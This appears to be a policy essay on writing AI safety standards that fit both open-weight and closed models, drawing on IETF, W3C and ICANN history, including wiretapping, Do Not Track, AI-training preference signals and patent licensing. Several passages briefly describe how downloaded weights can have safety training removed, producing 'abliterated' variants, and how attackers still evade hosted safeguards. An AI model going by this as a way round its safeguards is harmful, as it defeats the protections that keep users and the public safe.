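# Multistakeholder standards processes and safety rules for open-weight and closed AI models

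## Why one safety rule is hard to write for open-weight and closed models

In a multistakeholder process, firms, engineers, civil society groups and sometimes governments make rules together, and governments do not decide alone. Much of the Internet runs on rules made this way, including the formats in which computers exchange data and the terms on which companies sell domain names. In 2026 several bodies began to write safety rules for advanced AI. They all face the same difficulty because the developers who would have to follow the rules work in two very different ways. Some keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it, while others publish the model for anyone to download.

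### What publishing a model changes

A model is an enormous list of numbers, called weights, plus a fairly short program that applies them to whatever the user types in. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the output improves, so they contain whatever the model has learned. Copying the finished file of weights costs almost nothing. Training a leading model, by contrast, costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks guided by over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations.

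An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model is one that users reach only through a service that its developer or a licensed host controls. Some closed developers offer only a chat application, while others let outside programmers send the model requests from their own code or pay to have it trained further on their own examples (fine-tuning). Some open developers publish the training code and data along with the weights, but most do not, so "open source" is usually the wrong term for these models. Licences do little to restrain people once they have the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it.

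Suppose a criminal group finds a way to phrase requests that gets a model to write working ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. If the model is closed, every request passes through the developer's servers. The developer can spot the pattern, block the accounts and add a filter that catches the phrasing. The fix reaches everyone because the developer or its hosts control all the copies customers use. If no fix works, the developer can switch the model off.

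Now suppose the group has downloaded an open-weight model. The group runs it on its own machines, where the developer cannot see how it is used and has no account to block. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and the criminals have good reason not to. Hugging Face, the main site for downloading such models, can delete the faulty version. Bengio and colleagues think this significantly hinders casual misusers. But deletion does not affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere, so Bengio and colleagues call the release of weights irreversible.

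A safeguard is any measure by which a developer or host tries to stop serious harm from a model or its users. Some safeguards are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train that behaviour out again. Others, such as filters and account checks, run on a server around the model and are not included when someone downloads it. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" variants on Hugging Face, which are copies with the safeguards deliberately removed. They also cite research which found that users can weaken a model's safety training by accident, through fine-tuning that looks harmless, without standard tests detecting the change.

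Closed developers also lose control of their models. Attackers who try to get past a hosted model's safeguards still succeed at a high rate, and a thief who stole a closed model's weights would have something more dangerous than most open-weight models, with no safeguards. As of December 2025, no such theft had been publicly confirmed. Closed developers' advantage is mostly that they can do more after something goes wrong.

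The benefits of publishing a model's weights come from the same property as the risks. People who could never afford to train a model can adapt a published one to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. They can also run it on their own machines, which keeps sensitive data away from third parties. Outside researchers can examine the model for flaws, though Bengio and colleagues note that they are not guaranteed to find them, and that attackers can use the same access to find weaknesses that similar closed models share. The economic value of these benefits is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight AI and had to rely on evidence from related fields, such as an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run.

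Bengio and colleagues weigh the benefits and risks of publishing a model according to its capability. For a model too weak to be dangerous, the benefits may well outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. That may no longer hold for a stronger model, so a rule needs some way to separate stronger models from weaker ones.

### The same threshold, two different consequences

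A safety threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which a model needs extra measures, or at which its developer may not release it. It is an if-then commitment. For example, if tests suggest that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer must take certain measures before releasing it. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that kind of help after testing their models, and they released them with additional safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated documents setting out such commitments that year.

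An if-then safety rule can set the same condition for both kinds of developer, but it is hard to require the same response. A closed developer whose model meets the condition can still release it with filters, monitoring for suspicious use, and customer checks. An open-weight developer cannot attach these safeguards to a download. It can try to build protection into the weights, and the most promising method seems to be removing dangerous material from the data before training. Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. However, it may also remove useful abilities, and nobody yet knows how well such methods hold up against determined attackers. If the method fails, the developer's only remaining option is not to publish the weights.

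The same rule can therefore require a closed developer to add another layer of monitoring and an open-weight developer to give up the release. Open-source developers can fairly call that a ban on their way of working. But if the rule exempts open-weight models from whatever they cannot do, closed developers can object that the models with the fewest controls get the lightest treatment. Bengio and colleagues describe proposals to hold some open-weight models to special requirements, such as more rigorous testing before release, and others to excuse them from duties such as reporting to regulators.

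OpenAI faced this problem in the summer of 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since 2019. It delayed the release for more safety testing, in which its staff fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks to see what an attacker could do with it. The altered versions did not reach the company's own threshold for high capability. OpenAI concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available, and published it. People then made hundreds of copies without safeguards. OpenAI had assumed in its testing that they would, so the copies do not show that the test failed. Özcan and colleagues are troubled that OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the test and judged the result with no outside oversight, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. Without a shared standard, one company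 can publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

This matters more because open-weight models are close behind closed ones. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models led by less than a year. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) estimated a lead of about three months, counting only closed models that the public can use. With a three-month lead, a rule that only closed developers followed would delay the spread of a dangerous capability by roughly that long, if open-weight developers kept publishing at their present pace. If only open-weight developers followed the rule, it would not cover the most capable models.

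### Three bodies that make rules for the Internet

A shared rule needs a forum where people can write it. Three organisations have decades of experience getting commercial firms, volunteers and open-source programmers to agree on common rules. They differ in who may take part, who decides, and why people follow the rules.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which dates from 1986, maintains the protocols that carry data between computers. It has no members. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and everyone takes part as an individual, even if an employer pays for their time. By the IETF's own count, more than 7,000 people take part in a year. Governments have no formal role. Working groups decide by rough consensus, which means they must answer objections but need not satisfy everyone. The chair judges when a group has reached consensus, without counting votes, and a steering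 group gives final approval. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) explains that a committee of ten volunteers, whom the IETF picks at random from people with a record of taking part, appoints the steering group. The paper also reports complaints that big companies dominate by paying staff to contribute full-time, and cites an analysis that found the most influential tenth of contributors wrote 32% to 42% of draft standards between 2010 and 2019.

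Nobody has to use the IETF's standards. *There Are No Standards Police* (Nottingham 2024) takes its title from IETF engineers' stock reply to newcomers who expect enforcement. People follow the standards because a machine that does not use the common protocol cannot communicate with the others. This incentive is much weaker for standards that protect people than for standards that connect them. The IETF published the standard for encrypted web pages, HTTPS, in 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still did not use it by default. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the delay to cost and complexity, and the eventual change to free security certificates, browser warnings and a US government order covering federal sites. A safety rule for AI models looks more like HTTPS than like the protocols computers need to connect, since a developer who ignores it loses no connection to anyone.

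The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), founded by Tim Berners-Lee in 1994, writes the standards for web pages and browsers. Its members are organisations, and it had 335 in January 2026 according to W3C's *Who we are*. Fees depend on their size, type and location. In the examples on W3C's *Membership Fees*, a small company in India pays 1,905 dollars a year and a large one in France pays 59,500 euros. Individuals cannot become members, but a working group can invite them as experts, and anyone may join the less formal community groups, which cannot issue standards. Working groups decide by consensus, and the members review the result. If somebody lodges a formal objection, the staff try to mediate, and if they fail, the W3C Council sustains or overrules the objection.

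Adoption is voluntary here as well, and W3C lets the market decide whether a standard succeeds, which in practice mainly means the few companies that make browsers. A browser maker that disagrees with a feature will probably never build it, according to MDN's *Web standards*, a page in Mozilla's guide for web developers. Nottingham (2026), in *The Power of 'No' in Internet Standards*, recalls an engineer from a very large company announcing in public that its product would not implement a specification, clearly implying that the working group should drop it. Nottingham thinks engineers often have good technical reasons for refusing. Still, a firm that controls a widely used product can defeat a standard by refusing to implement it, even if it persuades no one that the standard is flawed.

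The third body, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), coordinates domain names. Companies called registries keep the master list of names under each ending, such as .com, and registrars sell those names to the public. According to *Civil Society & ICANN*, a guide from APC, a network of civil society organisations, businesses and civil society groups can take part through the organisation that drafts policy for general endings or through a community that advises ICANN's board. Governments also have a role. The drafting organisation's council votes first, and the board makes the final decision. In one case reported by the trade news site Domain Incite, the council unanimously approved new rules for moving names between registrars and sent them to the board. The rules were detailed enough to include a 50,000-dollar cap on what a registry may charge for transferring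 a very large portfolio.

Once the board agrees, registries and registrars have to comply. ICANN's *Consensus Policies* explains that their contracts with ICANN oblige them to follow the policies that the process produces. The contract text in ICANN's *Consensus Policies and Temporary Policies Specification* (2013) limits these policies to a list of topics. Registries for country endings such as .uk are outside this arrangement and adopt ICANN's policies only if they choose to, as a commentator on CircleID (2013) pointed out.

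Many people in the Internet bodies regard the lack of compulsion as a strength. In August 2012 the leaders of the IETF, W3C and three related organisations signed a statement of principles that included voluntary adoption, published in *Affirmation of the Modern Paradigm for Standards* (Housley, Mills and colleagues, 2013). Nottingham argues that if nobody has to adopt a standard, a bad one can fail quietly, so the committee does not have to get everything right the first time. That reasoning applies poorly to published weights. When a web standard fails, people go on using whatever they used before, but when a safety rule fails because one capable developer declined it, the result may be a dangerous model that nobody can recall. Contracts like ICANN's would not easily solve this, because they work only when a product depends on being listed. A domain name is useless until a registry lists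 it, whereas a downloaded model runs without being on any list. It is unclear whether a process of this kind can produce one rule that developers of both open-weight and closed models will accept and keep following.

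## Separating technical questions from questions of acceptable risk

Safety rules for AI models raise both technical questions and questions of acceptable risk. Engineers can find out whether a test gives the same result in a second laboratory, but no measurement can determine how much danger the public should accept in return for useful models. A standards body has to decide early which questions it will try to settle. The Internet bodies have made this decision differently, and their records give some idea of the drawbacks of each choice.

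### The IETF declines to design wiretaps

In the late 1990s, telephone calls were starting to move onto the Internet. Telephone companies had long helped the police with wiretaps, often because the law required it. Equipment makers built wiretapping features into their products, and some telephone standards bodies had written such features into their standards. While an IETF working group was designing how the parts of a distributed phone switch communicate, some participants asked whether it should include wiretapping features too. The IETF had never done anything like this, so its leaders opened the question to everyone.

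In the 1999 message that called for a debate on wiretapping, the IETF's leaders asked whether the IETF should build the wiretapping functions itself if somebody had to, so that they would be as secure as possible and easy to audit. They also asked whether leaving the job to another organisation would weaken the IETF's control over its own standards. Close to 500 people joined a mailing list on the subject, and about a tenth of them posted. At a meeting in Washington, 29 people spoke. Some thought governments had no right to wiretap at all. Others thought that somebody would build the feature anyway, and that the people who had developed the technology should do it. In a show of hands at the end, very few people strongly supported the IETF doing the work and many opposed it, but a sizable part of the audience abstained.

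In *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (RFC 2804), the IETF (2000) declined to consider wiretapping requirements when writing its standards. Wiretapping laws differ from country to country, and the IETF thought a body covering a single jurisdiction was a better place to write features that serve them. It also objected that a wiretapping feature makes a protocol more complex, which almost always weakens security, even when nobody is using it to listen in. The benefit looked small as well, because anyone with access to the network could already copy unencrypted traffic with ordinary diagnostic tools, and the IETF saw no engineering solution for traffic that users had encrypted properly.

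In RFC 2804, the IETF took no position on whether wiretapping is right or wrong, because its participants had no consensus and a protocol cannot detect whether its user is acting morally. The document's definition of wiretapping also leaves out legality. It defines a wiretap as the delivery of a message to a third party who is deliberately targeting the sender or recipient, without either of them knowing, when the sender would normally expect the message to stay private.

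The IETF's statement on wiretapping is a good model of a standards body keeping to what it knows. The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping is moral, but it told governments that a system allowing secret wiretaps is less secure for everyone, all the time, which they needed to know to make their own decisions. A body writing AI rules could likewise state that nobody can recall published weights and explain the consequences, without deciding whether they are acceptable.

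After the IETF's refusal, the network equipment maker Cisco published its own design for lawful interception. The IETF's steering group attached a note referring readers to RFC 2804 for an explanation of why such designs belong to individual vendors and not in IETF standards. Publishing the design was consistent with the policy, which had encouraged people to describe wiretapping methods openly so that others could find the flaws. But the IETF had given up the chance to shape Cisco's design.

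### Do Not Track

W3C took on both kinds of question in a similar case. Advertising companies place small elements on many websites, which lets them follow a person from site to site. In 2011 W3C set up the Tracking Protection Working Group to give people a way to say they did not want this. Its members included browser makers, publishers, advertising associations and privacy advocates, according to AdExchanger's *The 'Explainer'*, a trade-press guide to one of its meetings.

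A browser with the setting switched on adds the line "DNT: 1" to each request it sends to a website. "DNT: 0" means that the user agrees to tracking, and no line means that the user has not chosen. The difficult question was what a website should do when it receives the line, and the group addressed that in a separate document. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019) defines the signal and leaves the recipient free to ignore it. It also gives sites a way to reply with their tracking status and name the rules they claim to follow.

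*Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019) sets out one such set of rules. A site that the user meant to visit may still collect data about that visit, but may not pass it to outside companies that the rules bar from collecting it. An advertising company with an element on the page may not connect the visit to the same person's activity elsewhere. The rules make exceptions for billing, security, fixing bugs and limiting how often somebody sees the same advertisement, for users who consent, and for data that cannot be traced to a person. A company that disregards the signal must say so and give its reasons in its privacy policy.

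Each of these distinctions shifted revenue from some companies to others. A large site that people visit on purpose lost little, while a company that tracked people across other companies' sites could lose most of what it sold. The group could not have determined by experiment whether counting how often someone sees an advertisement deserved an exception.

The argument over the default setting was worse. In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal unless the user turned it off. SuikaWiki, a Japanese wiki, links to some of the reactions, including a headline about the online advertising industry's concern and a change to Apache, a widely used program for running websites. The change, titled "Apache does not tolerate deliberate abuse of open standards", made Apache discard the signal when it came from Microsoft's new browser.

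Fielding and Singer side with the critics in their final text. A general-purpose browser must leave the setting off until the user chooses, although a browser sold specifically to prevent tracking may switch it on. They argue that recipients will respect the signal only if they believe a person set it deliberately, and that a default would make it meaningless. Privacy advocates also had a reasonable point, because most people never change their settings, so the default decides what happens to most people's data. The choice of default settled most of the dispute, even though it looks like a small technical detail.

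The Digital Advertising Alliance, which ran the American advertising industry's own opt-out scheme, left the group in 2013. That September, W3C (2013) still described the draft of the signal as a snapshot of ongoing discussions. W3C invited companies to implement and test the signal's specification in August 2015 (W3C 2015) and the rules for websites in April 2016. The remaining members finished a text on what websites must do, but they never got the companies that would have to change their behaviour to accept it.

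The group's last charter began in January 2017 and assigned it one W3C staff member for a tenth of their time (W3C, *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter*, 2016). The group spent much of that period trying to show that the signal could handle the consent that European privacy law requires (W3C, *Tracking Protection Working Group*), which would have given websites a legal reason to take notice. It did not succeed, and W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019 and published both documents as Notes, which do not imply endorsement by W3C's members. Doty and colleagues and Fielding and Singer both say the group ended because too few companies had adopted the work or planned to. One of the group's drafts of that explanation blamed W3C members for being unwilling to implement the standard, but Wendy Seltzer of W3C's staff suggested instead that websites were not willing enough.

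W3C probably could not have solved the problem by specifying only the signal. The signal did nothing for privacy on its own, as Fielding and Singer admit, and it failed along with the rules for websites. Leaving the contested rules to another body helps only if that body takes them up, and no legislature or regulator did so in time to save the project.

### The AI Preferences group

The IETF is now working on a very similar signal for AI. Companies that train models use crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk, and many publishers want a say in how companies use their pages. Publishers usually rely on robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. AI companies interpret it in different ways, so publishers have to learn each company's rules and keep checking for changes. In September 2024 the Internet Architecture Board, which advises the IETF on long-term questions,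 held a workshop on the problem with people from Google, OpenAI, Meta, the *Financial Times*, News Corp, Mozilla and Creative Commons.

*Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (RFC 9969; Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) describes quick agreement that the existing situation helped nobody. There was also a good deal of distrust, which participants most often traced to the lack of any way to monitor whether AI companies respect publishers' preferences. Some doubted that stating preferences would be enough without enforcement or audits, but participants broadly agreed to leave both out, at least at the start.

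The IETF approved a working group in January 2025 with a charter that excludes technical enforcement and the auditing of AI training. According to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, the group must write a vocabulary for preferences, ways of attaching them to content, and a method for reconciling preferences that conflict. On paper, this is a very clear separation. The group was supposed to finish in August 2025.

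In April 2025 the IETF working group adopted a draft vocabulary from Open Future, a European policy organisation, as its starting point. Open Future's *IETF working group will further develop our proposal for an opt-out vocabulary* (2025) records that participants wanted wording less tied to European law and new categories for search and for inference, meaning the use of content by a model that has finished training. Open Future (2025) reported after a meeting in London that by July the inference category had become one of two main points of contention. In September the chairs asked for final objections, and several participants challenged the foundations of the drafts.

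In their slides for the next meeting, the IETF's *AI Preferences* (2025), the chairs conceded that this last call had failed. Many people had joined since the spring, and the chairs had not realised how strongly the group disagreed. The IETF's open process makes such surprises likely. EDRLab, a digital publishing organisation that took part, observed that anyone can join a discussion at any time and build support for an alternative. The IETF moved the deadline back a year.

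The objection that most changed the group's approach was that AI is a technique, not a purpose. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) compares a preference about AI to a preference about whether programmers may use Python on a page. Search engines use AI at many stages, even when they show only links, so a publisher who refused "AI" might also be refusing search. The group therefore switched to describing purposes, such as training a model or showing search results.

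Defining purposes turned out to be nearly as hard. At a meeting in April 2026, participants considered a narrow definition of AI training, covering models that can generate content or are designed to, and a broad one covering AI models in general. Some feared that under the narrow definition a company could train a model for another purpose and later use it to generate text. Others worried that the broad definition would catch useful tools such as spam filters. According to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), participants strongly preferred the broad version. Five months later, the draft *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) moved back towards the narrow one. It defined AI training as using content to modify the parameters of a *generative* model, and excluded models used only for other tasks, even if they can generate content.

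The search category is just as contentious. The IETF's *AI Preferences Working Group Materials* (2026) record an earlier discussion in which participants worried that a website that refused AI training could lose its place in search results. Keller and Thomson address this by letting permission for search override a refusal of training, so a search company may still train models on the publisher's pages if it uses those models only for search. The results must link to the original page and may contain excerpts but no summaries. This helps publishers keep the search traffic they depend on, and it also lets search companies train on pages that other AI companies would have to leave out.

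The September draft opens with a warning that its contents do not reflect the working group's consensus. The second deadline, August 2026, has passed. Keller and Thomson do not address whether, how or when anyone should follow a preference, which is the question that caused Do Not Track to fail. They also take no position on what a company should assume when a publisher has expressed no preference. At the April meeting, some participants wanted to list good reasons for ignoring a preference, such as academic research and accessibility, so that cautious libraries and universities would feel safe. One participant strongly opposed writing exceptions because that would be making policy, which the charter does not allow.

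Keller and Thomson's draft includes a section requiring developers who comply with preferences about training to pass those preferences on with any model they distribute. This duty would fall mainly on developers who publish weights, because a developer who keeps a model on its own servers does not distribute it. The group set out to define terms, but this section would add a rule that affects open-weight and closed developers differently. The group has not decided whether to keep it.

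Meanwhile, in late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a simpler signal proposed by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* uses the existing grammar of robots.txt and adds a label for each purpose, so that one entry can refuse training by every participating company. It is an individual submission to the IETF that the working group has not adopted. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary and promises implementation in the coming months. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, complains that the announcements and much of the press coverage left out how the signal relates to the unfinished standard and the wider policy debate.

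The companies interpret the signal differently. OpenAI describes it as a preference about training foundation models. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Google will also apply it to grounding, in which the Gemini model looks up web pages to support an answer. Keller and Thomson put grounding in a separate category. Rijo adds that websites relying on two older tags to keep their pages out of Microsoft's AI training will lose that protection on 1 March 2027 unless they switch. This looks a lot like Do Not Track, with one signal and several versions of the duty it creates. This time the companies receiving the signal have volunteered, which makes it much more likely to have some effect, but they have also decided for themselves what it requires.

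### Where the line falls for AI models

In AI safety, the technical questions are mainly about test methods and reporting formats. Suppose a standards body wants a test for whether a model helps untrained people carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure. Biologists and engineers can settle which tasks to set, what help the comparison group gets, how hard testers should try to remove the model's safeguards, and what a report must contain for another laboratory to repeat the work. When they disagree, they can usually try both versions and compare the results.

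Suppose that 12% of novices succeed with the model and 8% without it. Two experts can accept both figures and still disagree about whether the developer should publish the model. One may give more weight to the doctors and researchers who would use it, and the other to people who would be harmed and never agreed to take the risk. Someone with the authority to decide on behalf of the public has to settle that disagreement, and expertise in running the test does not confer that authority.

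Technical questions and questions of acceptable risk are harder to separate than this example suggests. With 100 novices in each group, an ordinary statistical test at the 5% level would miss a difference of that size about 85% of the time. To detect it four times out of five, the testers would need nearly 900 people in each group. They could keep the groups small and flag models on weaker evidence, but then they would hold back more harmless models. A statistician can calculate these error rates, but deciding how many missed dangers to accept to avoid one false alarm depends on how bad each mistake would be, so designing the test requires a judgment about acceptable risk.

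The choice of comparison group has the same problem. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. A new model will appear to add almost nothing if the comparison group may use the best open-weight model already available and the two are similar in ability, but it may look dangerous if the group may use only a search engine. Either comparison can be scientifically sound, but the first favours developers who release a model after someone else has released a similar one. If the body wrote only one comparison into the standard, it would be choosing between groups of developers.

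A standards body can check whether a technical choice also settles a question of acceptable risk by asking who would be worse off if it decided the other way. Nearly every technical choice leaves someone worse off, so the body cannot refer them all to a government. But if the choice determines whether a whole class of developers may release their models, the body should probably specify both candidate methods, require developers to report both results, and explain what follows from each. This keeps the decision visible to whoever has the authority to make it.

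### Private standards and public authority

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue for governing AI mainly through voluntary standards that private bodies write by consensus. An ideal system would be democratically accountable, expert, quick to adapt and cheap to enforce, but they think no real institution can be all of these at once, because the qualities conflict. Democratic procedures, for example, are often slow. Following the economist Harold Demsetz's warning against rejecting a workable arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable one, they compare standards with government regulation as it actually exists. They prefer standards because the people who write them are close to the technology, can revise them quickly and can apply them across borders.

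Mueller and Yoo admit that standards do not bind anyone, that industry may capture the process, and that the process may lack democratic legitimacy. They also admit that the people with the most expertise often have interests that differ from the public's. They believe careful institutional design and government support can make these problems manageable.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that developers' expertise should inform the rules, but that companies that stand to gain from lax supervision must not draft their own obligations. According to ARI, all three leading developers have retreated from their own safety commitments or found ways around them in the past two years, and no outside standard stopped them. ARI wants mandatory standards, with government having final authority to set and enforce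 them, and independent checks on whether developers comply. It says government should do the checking at first because no independent private industry yet exists to do it.

ARI also points out that the American government is already making decisions about acceptable risk without such a framework. In June 2026 the government effectively restricted deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme. If governments will intervene anyway, the case for leaving the level of acceptable risk to a voluntary process is weaker than Mueller and Yoo suggest, because the alternative may be government intervention without a published standard.

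The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they are strongest on different questions. Mueller and Yoo are convincing about test methods and reporting formats, which need frequent revision by people who understand the models. Developers also benefit from using the same ones. Their case is much weaker for the limit itself. Do Not Track had an open process, expert members and a finished text, but it still could not make companies accept a rule that would cost them money. ARI's objection applies fully to the limit. It applies less to a developer's engineer helping to write a reporting format, but it becomes stronger again wherever a technical choice, such as the choice of comparison, can determine who passes. Those parts of a test need reviewers who do not work for the developers.

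ARI's solution is a plan for American law, but people in the United States can download open-weight models that developers publish abroad. Other governments will set their own limits, and some will set none. In 2000, the IETF faced wiretapping laws that differed between countries and concluded that it was the wrong body to choose among them. A body writing AI standards will also have to leave that choice to governments, but if governments all use the same tests, each can apply its own limit to the same results.

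## Setting terms that open-source developers can meet

Governments can rely on common tests only if both open-weight and closed developers can meet the standard. Standards bodies usually try to ensure this by inviting everyone affected to take part. Two patent disputes of the early 2000s suggest that this does little to help when the terms assume that developers control copies of their work.

Both disputes involved open-source software, which anyone may copy, change and pass on. A patent holder can stop other people from using an invention, even in code they wrote themselves, so if a standard requires a patented technique, every program that follows the standard needs the patent holder's permission. A company that sells software can pay a fee on each copy, but a volunteer project earns nothing from its copies and does not know how many there are.

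### W3C gives up paid patent licences

In the Web's first years, companies mostly did not assert patents on its technology. But in 1998 and 1999, patents delayed five W3C specifications, including CSS, the language that sets the layout and colours of web pages. *Introducing the W3C Patent Policy* (Weitzner, 2005) lists the five and dates the start of work on a patent policy to October 1999. Weitzner, a W3C staff member, chaired the group that wrote the policy.

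*W3C Patent Policy Framework* (Herman, Peterson and colleagues, 2001), a draft the group published in August 2001, proposed that each working group choose between two kinds of licence when it started. Under royalty-free licensing, patent holders would let everyone use the patents a standard needed without payment. Under "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, or RAND, they could charge a reasonable fee but had to make licences available to everyone. The draft's six authors came from Microsoft, Hewlett-Packard, Philips, Apple, a law firm acting for W3C, and W3C itself. They argued that the Web was merging with telecommunications, broadcasting and consumer electronics, where companies were used to patenting their technology. Some in the group pointed out that telephone and electronics companies had done well with standards that required paid licences.

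Even when reasonable and non-discriminatory (RAND) terms set the same per-copy fee for everyone, the fee affects a company that charges for its software very differently from a project that gives its software away, and the project can't afford any fee.

W3C planned a single round of public comment, ending on 30 September, and a final policy by February 2002. By 12 October it had received more than 2,200 comments, which W3C's *Public Issues for Patent Policy Framework of 20010816* (2001) sorts by theme. Many people wrote that paid licences would hurt open-source developers and split the Web into free and paid parts. Some wrote that fear of infringing a patent would put people off a standard. A few supported RAND. Others complained about the process and asked W3C to bring open-source people into the group. The Register's *Tempers cool in Pay to Play Web row* (2001) reported that the group then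 consisted of W3C staff and members paying $5,000 each, so it did not hear from the free software community.

W3C responded quickly. In *Next steps in W3C Patent Policy process*, Weitzner (2001) announced that Eben Moglen of the Free Software Foundation and Bruce Perens, a co-founder of the Open Source Initiative, would join as invited experts with the same say in decisions as the members. W3C also promised a second round of comment and public summaries of every meeting. Lawrence Rosen, the Open Source Initiative's lawyer, also joined. The three were heavily outnumbered, as Weitzner lists 48 other participants, mostly from companies such as IBM, Microsoft and Nokia.

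In February 2002 the group published a new draft without the RAND option. Anyone who helped to write a standard would have to license the necessary patents for free, according to W3C's *World Wide Web Consortium Releases New Draft of Patent Policy* (2002). It is hard to know how much the three newcomers influenced this change. They joined four months before the draft appeared, but the protest had already made the paid option very unpopular, and W3C had heard concerns from its own members.

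Their influence is clearer in the compromise that followed. Patent holders insisted that the free licence cover only software that implements the standard. Anyone who used the same patented technique for something else in the same program might still have to pay. *Please Help Pass W3C Patent Policy* (Perens, 2002) explained to fellow programmers why the three had given way. Patent holders wanted W3C's name on their standards and would give something up for it, but if W3C asked for more, they would take their work to a standards body that allowed fees, and open-source developers would lose everything they had won. Perens also estimated that each of the three had spent an eighth to a quarter of their time on the policy.

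In *FSF's Position on W3 Consortium “Royalty-Free” Patent Policy* (2003), the Free Software Foundation, which Moglen had represented, called the policy a significant step but objected that a programmer who departs even slightly from the standard loses the licence's protection. Free software is supposed to let people change anything. The limit also conflicts with the GNU General Public License (GPL), a widely used free software licence. As a workaround, Perens had suggested putting the patented part under a more permissive licence and linking it to the rest of the program.

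W3C's director, Tim Berners-Lee, approved the policy in May 2003. Nobody in the working group had raised a formal objection, according to the decision as quoted by Cover Pages (2003), a news archive on technical standards. W3C reissued the policy in February 2004 with updated links and one administrative change.

### The exception procedure

The adopted policy, W3C (2004), obliges an organisation to license its patents for free only if it joins a working group or otherwise agrees to do so. When W3C asks, members outside the group must disclose any patent they know of that they believe the standard requires, but they need not license it for free. Those that join give up fees only on patents that anyone following the standard would unavoidably infringe. A participant can exclude a particular patent by naming it within 150 days of the group's first public draft.

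If someone discloses a necessary patent that is not available for free, W3C convenes a Patent Advisory Group, which consists mainly of member organisations in the working group. The advisory group may find that the problem has gone away, ask for more information, tell the engineers to design around the patent, or recommend ending the work or withdrawing a finished standard. After trying everything else, it can propose by consensus to include the patented technology on other terms. The proposal then needs public comment, a review by the members and the director's approval. Weitzner said at the time that an exception would need nearly unanimous support.

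Four years after the policy's adoption, Weitzner's slides described experience with it as "unremarkable". W3C still uses the procedure. In September 2025 it set up an advisory group over a patent that might affect the Open Screen Application Protocol, which would let one device display or control a presentation running on another. The group recommended continuing the work, according to CADE's *W3C clears path for continued work on Open Screen Application Protocol*.

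Invited experts have no right to sit on these advisory groups, although a group may ask them in. Moglen, Perens and Rosen had been invited experts, so people in their position could have been absent when a group considered an exception. They did not need to be there because the policy made free licensing the default and required anyone who wanted a fee to overcome a series of obstacles. Such a rule protects volunteers, nearly all of whom lack the time to attend every working group.

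### A free licence that open-source projects could not use

In 2004 an IETF working group called MARID was trying to make email harder to forge. It proposed that the owner of a domain such as example.com publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. A server receiving a message with an example.com sender address could then check whether the sending server was on the list.

An email carries more than one sender address, however. The sending server gives one when it connects, and the message itself contains others, including the one the reader sees. One camp wanted to check the address given during the connection, so that the receiving server could refuse a forgery before accepting the message. SPF, a scheme that programmers outside the IETF had already developed, worked this way. The other camp thought a check was pointless unless it covered something the reader sees. Sender ID,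 the proposal Microsoft backed, used an algorithm to find the address in the message of the party most likely responsible for sending it.

Microsoft had applied for patents that probably covered Sender ID, and it offered a free licence. The Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Position Regarding Sender ID* (2004) explains why Apache, which produces the spam filter SpamAssassin, turned it down. The licence required a signed agreement, and licensees could not pass on their rights. Under an ordinary open-source licence, an Internet provider can adapt SpamAssassin and give the result to its customers, who can adapt it again, because each copy comes with permission to do so. Under Microsoft's terms, each person who wanted to redistribute the program had to contact Microsoft, which would also have told Microsoft what its competitors were planning.

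Apache also objected that the licence covered only software that complied with the specification, because Internet software often fails to comply exactly. Nor did Apache know what it would be licensing, because Microsoft had not disclosed its patent applications. They became public on 16 September, according to the chronicle in Cover Pages (2004), six days after the group's final round of comments had closed. Rosen had been negotiating with Michele Herman of Microsoft since July, with little success. The two had also worked on W3C's patent policy.

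Two days after Apache's letter, Debian's *DEPLOY* (2004) announced that the Debian project, which assembles a free operating system from thousands of open-source programs, could not use Sender ID either. Debian promises its users that everything in the system is free to modify and redistribute, so it would have had to remove Sender ID from any program that included it. Later in September the Internet provider AOL withdrew its support, citing the IETF's concerns and the lukewarm response from open-source developers.

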